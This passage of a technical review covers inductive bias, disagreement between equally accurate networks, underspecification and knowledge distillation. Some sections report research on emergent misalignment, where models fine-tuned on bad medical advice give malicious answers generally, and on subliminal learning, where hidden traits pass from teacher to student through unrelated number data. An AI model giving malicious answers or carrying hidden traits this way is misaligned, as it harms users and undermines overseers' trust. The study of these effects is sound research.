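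Almost all random ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, whatever their depth or weight size. In networks with tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Scaling a single unit shows part of the reason. Multiplying the weights and bias of a ReLU unit by 10 makes its output 10 times as large but doesn't change its shape. The same change turns sin(x) into sin(10x), which oscillates 10 times as fast.

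Other components also affect complexity. Connections that let a layer's input bypass its non-linear units lowered it for every type of unit, and layer normalisation made complexity independent of the size of the weights. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity, while width had no effect. An untrained GPT-2 with random weights also tended to produce compressible sequences of tokens, and changing its units had broadly the same effects as in the simpler networks.

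Teney and colleagues then built a network without this preference, whose weights directly set the size of each wave. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. They reproduced Chiang and colleagues' results with a different loss function, but could not do so with this network. They therefore argue that the cause is the parametrisation, the rule that turns weights into a function, and that "loss landscape" is a misleading name for it.

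The preference also affects trained networks. Architectures that produced more complex functions with random weights tended to do so after training too. When Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, it did not end at a complex solution. The preference helps only when the target is mostly low-frequency. In a LessWrong roundup of papers, Quintin describes networks without the low-frequency preference that still worked well, or even better, on some tasks. Quintin wishes the researchers had tested them on a more realistic problem, ideally language modelling.

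### Convolution and symmetry

Convolution and built-in symmetry make some functions impossible, not just unlikely as a preference for low frequencies does. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Suppose a layer turns a 32 × 32 colour image into 16 maps of the same size. It has about 50 million weights if every output is connected to every input, but only 432 if it uses 3 × 3 filters. Except at the edges, shifting the image shifts the maps, so the layer doesn't have to learn to detect the same shape separately in each place.

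This probably helps explain why the convolutional networks of Zhang and colleagues generalised much better than their fully connected ones, which had similar numbers of weights. But they trained every network with SGD, so part of the gap may come from how SGD behaves in each architecture rather than from the architecture alone. The counting argument also favours convolution. In the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues for convolutional networks, a nine-weight filter connecting two channels counts as nine weights whatever the image size. Only the last layer's contribution grows with the image.

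The effect of a symmetry is easiest to calculate when the order of the inputs doesn't matter. A function of ten binary inputs can have a different output for each of 1,024 combinations. If the network adds the inputs together before doing anything else, its output can depend only on how many of them are 1. There are 11 possible totals, so 11 examples, one for each total, determine the whole function. But such a network can't learn a function that does depend on the order, however much data it is trained on.

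A network with built-in symmetry can still learn many different functions, and the optimiser affects which one it learns. EGNN has rotational symmetry built in, but when Stupariu and Manolache trained it on three-dimensional shapes, it was more accurate with Muon than with Adam.

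## Equal accuracy does not mean the same function

Even with the architecture, data and optimiser fixed, training can produce many different functions. Test accuracy often doesn't distinguish them, because it measures how many inputs a model gets right, not which ones. Two models can be compared by their agreement, the share of inputs on which they give the same output.

### What accuracy implies about agreement

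Two models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 80% of inputs. They agree on exactly 80% if they never make a mistake on the same input, and on everything if they make exactly the same mistakes. Only near-perfect accuracy guarantees high agreement. Two models that are each 99.9% accurate must agree on at least 99.8% of inputs.

Independently trained networks often fall near the middle of this range. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that two runs disagree, on average, as often as one run is wrong, if the runs are well calibrated as a group. Suppose 70% of runs label an image "cat" and 30% label it "dog". Calibration means that 70% of such images are cats and 30% are dogs. A second run's label is then as likely to be "cat" as the true label is, so the first run disagrees with the second as often as it is wrong. By this rule, two networks with 90% accuracy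 agree on about 90% of inputs.

For models that predict a number, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, measure disagreement D by the average squared difference between two predictions. If f̄ is the average of models f₁ and f₂, and MSE is the mean squared error, then

D(f₁, f₂) = 2[MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 MSE(f̄)].

If both models have an error of 1 and their average has an error of 0.8, their disagreement D is 0.8. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging the two models would help.

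The formula also shows when networks must compute similar functions. Two networks with n units each can be combined into one network with 2n units that computes their average. If the best network with 2n units has an error only 0.01 lower than the best with n units, then any two n-unit networks that reach the lowest error possible for their size have a D of at most 0.04, however different their weights. But this guarantee holds only if training finds nearly the best network of its size, which gradient descent may not do.

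### Runs that differ only in their seed

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights. The networks reached similar accuracy but predicted different labels for many images, while snapshots from a single run mostly predicted the same labels. They also made variants of a trained network by moving its weights in random directions, or by sampling from the weights it had passed through late in training. At similar accuracy, the variants' predictions differed less from the original network's than those of an independently trained network did. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These differences between independent runs help explain why averaging their predictions works so well. A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still gives this explanation.

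Runs can differ much more on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs agreed on 93.1% of labels on average. This agreement is higher than the calibration rule predicts because the runs shared many mistakes. All 100 were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 examples.

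They then tested the runs on sentences where a shortcut fails. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will conclude that it does. On these swaps, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Few training examples contradicted the shortcut, so runs that relied on it fitted the training data about as well as runs that didn't. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that relied on word overlap and those that used sentence structure lay in separate basins.

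*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five training runs, each with a different seed, at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 to 410 million weights. It measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the runs' predictions for the next token. The runs first became more alike, as they all learned how common each token is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart, as they began to use context in different ways, even though their loss kept falling. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, the runs differed more after training than before it.

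The trend with size suggests that large language models may agree more closely on ordinary text, but models with 410 million weights are far too small to settle this.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The earlier example with two features that are almost always equal is a simple case, because a test set of ordinary size may contain no example on which the solutions give different outputs.

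A model can also fail in a new setting because it learned a feature that predicts well only in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model for that data would use them, and every good run should fail in the same way once the marks are gone. Underspecification differs in that some runs fail and others don't, and ordinary test accuracy doesn't show which ones will fail.

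To tell the two problems apart, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in choices such as the random seed, then gave them stress tests. These tests measured accuracy on particular subgroups, on data from a changed distribution, or on pairs of inputs that differed in one controlled way. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models with nearly the same ordinary test performance got different results on the stress tests. A better model can therefore exist without any loss of ordinary accuracy, but identifying it requires knowing which behaviour to test for.

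### Equal pre-training loss

Language models raise a similar question, since developers often compare them by their loss on held-out text. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models on sentences from an artificial grammar, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features to recover parts of the sentence structure:

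| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table predicts missing words perfectly but has the least useful features. All three models come so close to the lowest possible loss that their predictions must be nearly the same. This result differs slightly from the results on seeds because it shows that models that compute almost the same function can still have different internal features, which affect what the models learn next.

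Recent work finds similar effects in larger models trained on real text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of OLMo-2 with 1 billion weights. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pre-training loss from 2.609 to 2.706, but the model did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the optimiser instead. Pre-training data mix sources such as web pages, mathematics and code, and a model can reach a low average loss while being far from the best weights for each source. The method takes small steps on one source after another, then passes the total movement to an ordinary optimiser. This favours weights where the sources' gradients point in similar directions. In a model with 3 billion weights, the method left the pre-training loss almost unchanged but lowered the loss on other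 data by 0.012 and improved accuracy by up to 15% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Liu and colleagues also found that, at equal pre-training loss, flatter models did better on later tasks. The evidence from current models is mixed. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with different learning rates and batch sizes. Models with lower validation loss did better on the fine-tuning task, and flatness added little reliable information. Flatness was more closely related to how well the models still followed general instructions. Among eight models trained with Muon or AdamW, sharper models tended to follow general instructions less well (rank correlation −0.71), but the sample is too small for much confidence.

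### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers in one area, such as medicine, can make it behave badly in general, for example by giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A narrower rule of giving bad advice only about medicine would also fit the training data. In the Alignment Forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues ask why training reaches the general solution instead.

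A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice from other areas to the training data did not limit the misalignment to medicine without also removing most of the bad medical advice. The model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the share of bad advice was low enough to remove general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

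An explicit penalty worked. During training, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's on non-medical questions, and added it to the loss. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, the model could seem misaligned only on medical questions, but scaling up the change that fine-tuning had made to its weights brought the general misalignment back.

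Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in three set-ups. One added a single trained vector to the model's internal activations, and the other two used LoRA adapters of different sizes, which are small sets of extra weights. They made three tests:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled each solution up and down and measured the training loss. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller norm.
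- **Stability under perturbation.** They replaced the trained weights x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 0.8 of x. For the same amount of noise, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster.
- **Further training.** They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The model returned to the general solution.

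The first result means that the general solution has a lower loss on the data than the narrow one, so this is not purely a case of implicit bias. The third result suggests that no loss barrier keeps training at the narrow solution once the penalty is removed.

It is less clear why a model that is bad at everything should be better at imitating bad medical advice. In the comments, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions and incurs a large loss when it misses one. If the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 0.69. A narrow model that gives it 0.6 on 95% of questions and 0.001 on the rest has a loss of 0.83, even though its average probability is higher. A commenter objected that language models can easily recognise medical questions. The researchers had not yet tested the explanation.

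Later results mostly support the preference for the general solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues that reaches the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a solution with less general misalignment at the same or lower training loss, and found none that was clearly better. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that different kinds of harmful data change the weights in similar directions and the resulting models are linearly connected.

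The exact percentages are less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces emergent misalignment but finds it sensitive to superficial features of the data. A difference in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that longer test questions substantially change the measured rate of misalignment, which explains much of the disagreement over whether mixing in harmless data helps.

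### When the differences matter

The choice of run hardly matters for average accuracy on familiar data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on one half was only 0.02% better than average on the other. The runs made nearly independent mistakes, so their differences in accuracy average out over many new images. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. This did not hold when training was unstable or when the test data came from a different distribution, which is where the BERT runs diverged.

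Models with the same average accuracy can also differ in behaviour that the loss doesn't measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs of the same fine-tuning for each model and dataset. In the most variable case, a small Llama model's score for complying with harmful requests ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Disagreement between equally accurate models also causes trouble when a company replaces one with another, because software built around the old model may depend on its particular answers.

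Networks with similar average accuracy can give the same patient different diagnoses. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image collection and architecture, changing only the starting weights of the last layer. Almost all of them had an accuracy that statistical tests could not distinguish from that of the best network in their group. Yet the networks disagreed on the diagnosis for 1.2% of images in one combination with blood cell images, and for 50% in one with breast ultrasound. This disagreement does not depend on the tests, which are weak evidence that the networks were equally good, since accuracy on breast ultrasound differed by up to 16% between runs of one architecture.

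Larger networks disagreed less when they were also more accurate. On retinal scans, a larger network raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 runs agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend using several networks and referring a case to a doctor when they disagree. This does not catch every mistake, because all 50 networks gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images.

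## Training one network to copy another

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to match the outputs of a teacher network. Engineers use it mainly to replace a large network, or an ensemble of networks that average their predictions, with a smaller one that takes less computation to run. They usually judge the student by its accuracy, which is often good, but its fidelity (how closely its outputs match the teacher's) is often poor, even when the student has the same architecture as the teacher and could therefore copy it exactly.

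### The distillation loss

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities. In distillation, the conversion includes a temperature τ:

pⱼ(z, τ) = exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ).

A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 at τ = 1, but 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16 at τ = 4. In the form that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015, the loss on one example is

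α × (cross-entropy with the true label) − (1 − α) τ² Σⱼ pⱼ(z_t, τ) log pⱼ(z_s, τ),

where z_t and z_s are the teacher's and student's logits. The second term is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. These probabilities contain more information than a label, such as which wrong classes the teacher finds plausible. Raising the temperature makes the unlikely classes count for more. At very high temperatures, the second term behaves like the squared difference between the two sets of logits, so every class counts equally.

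### Why copying is harder than predicting

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, argue that the usual explanations of why neural networks generalise give no reason to expect high fidelity. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many different functions predict well on new data, and ordinary training only has to find one of them.
2. The flatness of good solutions, the architecture's inductive bias and the optimiser's implicit bias help training find such a function. They do so without regard to the teacher.
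3. To match the teacher on every input, the student must at least match it on the distillation data, so it has to come close to the lowest possible distillation loss.
4. Training often stops well short of that loss.

In ordinary training, they write, "we are saved by not needing to solve the optimization problem well".

The second step needs a qualification. If the teacher has the same architecture and optimiser as the student, the same biases shape both networks, which should make them more alike than two arbitrary functions that fit the data. But independent runs with identical settings still disagree on many inputs, so shared biases are not enough to lead the student to the teacher's function. The third step follows logically, but it gives only a necessary condition, because a student can match the teacher on all the distillation data and still differ elsewhere. The fourth is an empirical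 claim, and most of their experiments address it.

They set α = 0, so that the students learned only from the teacher's outputs, and measured fidelity mainly by agreement on test inputs. They also checked how well each teacher agreed with students of a different, independently trained teacher, because accurate networks agree on many inputs anyway.

### From digits to photographs

Copying worked on an easy task. Stanton and colleagues trained a small teacher network, LeNet-5, on only 200 MNIST images, so that it was about 85% accurate and made mistakes for a student to copy. A student with the same architecture then learned from the teacher's outputs on the 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 other images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set. The teacher was wrong on about 15% of the test set, so the student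 must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

The same procedure worked much less well for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. Test agreement between student and teacher rose as synthetic pictures from an image generator were added to the distillation data, but it stayed below 80% even with 50,000 of them. The student's accuracy, which had been higher than the teacher's, fell towards the teacher's level.

Low fidelity was not specific to these networks or images. VGG students agreed with an ensemble of five VGG networks on at most 85% of CIFAR-100 test images. Film reviews from IMDB and photographs from ImageNet gave these results:

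| Data and teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, one network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB, ensemble of five | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, one network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet, ensemble of five | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

A lack of capacity cannot be the main cause of the mismatch between student and teacher, because a student with the teacher's architecture can represent the teacher's function. When the teacher was an ensemble, making the student deeper raised their agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Surprisingly, ensembles were easier to copy than single networks. Stanton and colleagues suggest that this is because averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes.

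### Too little data or failed optimisation

A student could have low fidelity to its teacher because the distillation data do not determine the teacher's function, or because training does not make the student match the teacher even on those data.

To test the first explanation, Stanton and colleagues trained students on more varied images, using an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher. With ordinary random crops and flips and a temperature of 4, students agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of test images. The best alternative, Mixup, raised this only to about 86%. Adding random noise images or unrelated photographs of house numbers made students worse by every measure. Students of an independent teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so much of the agreement did not come from copying.

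They also tested whether it was a mistake to reuse the teacher's training images, on which its outputs are unusually confident. They split CIFAR-100 in half and trained the teacher on one half. Students that learned from the other half matched the teacher more closely but were less accurate than students that reused the teacher's images. Using both halves gave the best results, but agreement still reached only about 85%.

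The evidence fits the second explanation better. Stanton and colleagues found that agreement on the distillation data fell as the data became more varied. A ResNet-56 student of a single teacher reached only 95% agreement with 50,000 synthetic images. With rotations, vertical flips or colour changes, agreement was between 80% and 90%, and with all three together it was about 60%. Yet the combination that was hardest to match in training gave higher test agreement than some easier ones.

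With only crops and flips, the ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly on the training images, so the low test agreement must come from too little information about the teacher's function. More varied data supply that information, but the student then no longer matches the teacher on the training data. Stanton and colleagues attribute the poor match mostly to optimisation, though their results show that both problems matter and that reducing one makes the other worse.

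### Starting part of the way to the teacher

To study the optimisation problem separately, they used a smaller network, ResNet-20, as both teacher and student on CIFAR-100. They replaced batch normalisation because it stores averages from training, and two networks with the same weights but different stored averages can make different predictions. After this change, a student that found the teacher's weights would have perfect fidelity.

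The student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the training images after 300 epochs (passes through the data), and on 83.3% after 5,000 epochs with SGD. Agreement rose by only about 2 percentage points over the last 4,000 epochs, and at that rate full agreement would take more than 30,000 further epochs. Switching to Adam lowered agreement.

They then started students part of the way towards a known solution. If θ_t is the teacher's final setting of the weights and θ_r is a random one, the student's starting weights were

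θ_s = λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_r.

With λ at 0.25 or below, training ended at a distillation loss well above the minimum, and the student disagreed with the teacher on many images. With λ at 0.375 or above, the loss fell to its lowest value and agreement was almost 100%. A good solution therefore existed and SGD could converge to it, but SGD did not reach it from a random start. On a two-dimensional slice through the loss landscape, the students with low λ ended in a different basin from the teacher's, with higher loss.

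This is strong evidence that optimisation failed in this network, but it doesn't show why. Two basins can look separate in a slice even when a curved path of low loss connects them, as happens for ordinary classifiers. Agreement was also still rising after 5,000 epochs, so the student may have been moving slowly across a plateau rather than sitting at a spurious minimum. ResNet-20 is also too small to fit all the CIFAR-100 labels. Networks with more weights than they need usually reach low loss more easily, so the failure might be milder in a larger student.

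### When a less faithful student is more accurate

A perfect copy has exactly the teacher's accuracy. To do better than the teacher, a student has to disagree with it. The difference between their accuracies is

(share of inputs where only the student is right) − (share of inputs where only the teacher is right).

The ImageNet student trained to copy a single teacher disagreed with that teacher on 14.5% of test images. The student was 0.5 percentage points more accurate, so on those images it was right and the teacher wrong slightly more often than the reverse. When both networks are wrong, giving different answers lowers fidelity but doesn't affect the accuracy of either.

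Disagreement can help when the two networks have the same architecture, because some of the teacher's mistakes are accidents of a particular run, and a student with its own random start is unlikely to repeat all of them. The teacher's probabilities also act as a regulariser by discouraging extreme confidence. But if the teacher is much better than an ordinary network of the student's size, it is more likely to be right when they disagree, so higher fidelity should improve accuracy. With an ensemble of three teachers on CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy did rise slightly as its fidelity rose.

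The most faithful student was not always the most accurate. In the experiment that split CIFAR-100 in half, the students with lower fidelity had higher accuracy, even though the teachers included ensembles. Stanton and colleagues think fidelity had not improved enough for the student to benefit from the teacher's better predictions.

### Very long training on consistent inputs

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, give the best reason to be more optimistic. They treat distillation as matching the student's function to the teacher's, and recommend giving both networks exactly the same version of each image, including the same random crop. They also recommend using mixup to create inputs between the original images, and training for far longer than usual.

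Their teacher was a very large ResNet that needed about ten times as much computation as the student, a ResNet-50. The number of epochs is in brackets:

| Data | Student, shorter run | Student, longest run | Teacher | Same network trained from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 77.5% (1,000) | 96.9% (1,000,000) | 97.8% | 66.4% |
| Pets | 82.8% (300) | 91.1% (30,000) | 91.0% | 74.2% |
| Food101 | 83.3% (100) | 87.2% (3,000) | 86.2% | 74.6% |
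| SUN397 (scenes) | 68.3% (100) | 74.3% (3,000) | 74.2% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet | 80.3% (300) | 82.3% (9,600) | 83.0% | 78.2% |

The students matched or passed the teacher on three datasets and ended slightly below it on the other two. To achieve this, the student and teacher had to receive the same inputs. A common shortcut is to compute the teacher's output once for each image and reuse it while the student sees altered versions. On ImageNet, this gave 78.1% accuracy after 1,200 epochs and 77.0% after 9,600. On Flowers102, it led to a much lower distillation loss but worse predictions on new images, because the student could memorise the teacher's outputs at a small number of points.

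The inputs do not have to resemble the test images. Beyer and colleagues trained a student on photographs of food, using the scores the teacher gave each photograph for various breeds of pet. The student then classified about 30% of real pet photographs correctly, while random guessing among the 37 breeds would give under 3%. The teacher's outputs on irrelevant inputs evidently contain information about how it responds to other inputs.

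These results show that longer training can close most of the accuracy gap between student and teacher. Beyer and colleagues reported only accuracy, however, so we can't tell how closely the student copied the teacher. On Pets, two networks that are each 91% accurate could disagree on up to 18% of the test images. On Food101, the student was a percentage point more accurate than the teacher, so it cannot have been an exact copy. Stanton and colleagues also tried consistent inputs, Mixup and longer training, and found that these improved accuracy but left large differences between the student's and teacher's predictions.

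Training length alone is unlikely to explain the different conclusions. A million epochs on the 1,020 Flowers102 images took about 2 million updates, roughly as many as the longest ResNet-20 run, assuming the batch size of 128 that Stanton and colleagues normally used. But a ResNet-50 is far larger than a ResNet-20, and the flower task has far fewer images. Measuring agreement in students trained for as long as those of Beyer and colleagues would show whether low fidelity is limited to training of ordinary length or persists when training is longer.

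### How much the student learns from the teacher

A student can improve during distillation without learning much about the teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, used two control groups to measure what the teacher contributes. In the first, they trained networks only on the true labels, starting from the teacher's initial weights but with the data in a different order. In the second, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which contained no information about the input.

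All the distilled students learned from a mixture of the teacher's outputs and the true labels. The agreement figures below are for a 90% weight on the teacher's outputs, and the accuracies are the best across weights of 10%, 50% and 90%. Each row shows one teacher, and the teacher and student had the same architecture in every row except the last.

| Network and data | Agreement, labels only | Agreement, distilled | Accuracy, distilled | Accuracy, uniform targets |
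|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 84.7% | 84.9% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet, teacher trained on altered images | 80.4% | 86.4% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| VGGish, SpeechCommands (audio) | 85.6% | 88.6% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Nano-GPT, TinyShakespeare (text) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, ImageNet | 73.6% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.4% |

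In the first four rows, students with uninformative targets were the most accurate. Distillation can therefore improve accuracy by making the student less confident. Distillation did better than uniform targets on text and on ImageNet, where the teacher was larger than the student.

In the first two rows, students learned almost nothing specific to the teacher. On ordinary TinyImageNet, the teacher had fitted the training images so closely that its outputs nearly matched the labels, leaving little else to copy. Strongly altering the teacher's training images prevented such a close fit, and its students then agreed with it more.

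When students did copy the teacher, agreement rose more on inputs where the teacher was wrong than where it was right. In the text network, it rose by up to 10% on the teacher's mistakes and by just over 2% on its correct predictions, compared with the best control. Widening the student from 10% to 100% of the teacher's width increased the gain on correct predictions about 2.4 times and the gain on mistakes more than 5 times. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety risk. However, some of the imbalance is expected, because independent networks already agree on most inputs that the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise.

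### Distillation with little data

In these experiments, the student had access to the teacher's entire training set. The teacher's outputs should matter more when the student has fewer images. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained teachers on all the data and students on a fraction of it. They also tested label smoothing, which mixes each label with a uniform distribution and so closely resembles the control with uniform targets. On CIFAR-100, the gains in accuracy over ordinary labels, in percentage points, were:

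| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Regularisation alone cannot explain gains of this size. The teacher's training data included images that the student's did not, and the teacher's probabilities passed on some of that information. Replacing these probabilities with only the teacher's most probable class reduced the gains.

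Students whose fidelity improved most over training on labels also gained the most accuracy, whereas Stanton and colleagues found that more faithful students could be less accurate. The difference arises because a student trained on a tenth of the data without the teacher's help would be far less accurate than the teacher, so matching the teacher more closely corrects many more predictions than it spoils. There is little to gain when the student and teacher have the same data and architecture. Fidelity stayed below 100% in both studies.

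The studies also seem to disagree about the effect of temperature. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that higher temperatures improved accuracy when data were scarce, but Mason-Williams and colleagues found that they reduced copying. Mason-Williams and colleagues left the factor τ² out of their loss, so raising the temperature also reduced the teacher's influence relative to that of the true labels. This may account for the difference.

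### Language models

Language models add another difficulty, because a teacher can give many answers to one question. Standard methods often train the student on one sampled answer per question. If the teacher samples a fresh answer on every pass through the data, this matches the full distillation loss on average. If the answer stays fixed, a student that fits its training data perfectly gives that answer a probability close to 1, even if the teacher gave it only 0.3.

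In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained smaller DistilGPT2 students to copy a GPT-2 teacher that answered biomedical questions. Students trained on a single answer per question gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher. With five answers per question, the variation in the students' answers correlated more strongly with the teacher's, but still weakly. In another experiment, where all the students had the same starting weights and training answers, their answers instead varied slightly more than the teacher's.

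Cui and Pei found that small random changes to a student's pre-trained weights before distillation made its answers less similar to the teacher's and increased the variation between students. They think the changes sent training into different basins. They measured similarity by comparing numerical summaries of the answers' meaning, so this result doesn't show whether the answers matched exactly. The models are also very small by current standards.

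Average performance can also hide copying failures in language models. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) note in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that a student can come close to its teacher's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, yet differ in how truthfully it answers or how it judges ethical questions. They suggest this happens because the distillation text contains few examples of such behaviour and a small student prioritises more common patterns. Their repair method improved GPT-2 and Qwen students' scores for truthfulness and ethical judgement by up to about 8%, usually while changing perplexity by less than 1%. Perplexity is therefore a poor test of whether a student has copied these behaviours.

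### Starting from the teacher's initial weights

Students that started near the teacher's final weights copied it well, but starting from the teacher's initial weights did not improve agreement with its predictions when Stanton and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20. Over ten trials for each condition, students that started from the teacher's initial weights agreed with it on 77.10% of test images, and students with new random weights agreed on 77.17%. Sharing initial weights did make the internal activations slightly more similar.

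This fits Frankle and colleagues' finding that two runs started from the same initial weights usually do not stay linearly connected. Runs copied from a network slightly later in training did stay connected, so a student might do better if it started from the teacher's weights a little way into training. Stanton and colleagues did not try this.

Good starting weights can also speed up learning without improving the final result. Beyer and colleagues found that starting the student from pre-trained weights raised its ImageNet accuracy by more than 2 percentage points in short runs. After 4,800 epochs, however, students that started from random weights were slightly ahead.

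### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Starting from the same weights matters much more in another kind of distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any visible reference to owls and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the numbers, and this student came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning, and it mostly failed when the teacher and student were built from different models.

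Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about ∇f(x)·Δ. With half the squared difference as the loss, one gradient step changes the student's weights by

η(∇f(x)·Δ)∇f(x).

The component of this change along Δ is proportional to (∇f(x)·Δ)², which is never negative. To first order, a step on any input therefore either moves the student towards the teacher or leaves its position along Δ unchanged.

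A network with three weights shows how training on an unrelated output can change a preference. Its weights a, b and c all start at 1, its "number" output is ab, and its "preference" output is ac. Training the teacher to raise its preference to 1.21 moves a and c to 1.1, which also raises its number output to 1.1. A student that starts from the same weights and learns only to match the teacher's number output ends with a and b at about 1.05. Its preference rises to about 1.05 because it also depends on a. In a network with a separate hidden unit for each output, the same training would leave the student's preference at 1.

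This is consistent with the negative result with ResNet-20. In the language experiments, the shared starting point is a fully trained model, and the teacher is a slight modification of it. The ResNet-20 teacher had moved far from its random initial weights, so an argument that assumes small changes doesn't apply. The outcomes also differ, since a student can pick up one preference and still disagree with its teacher on many other inputs.

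#### The role of the optimiser

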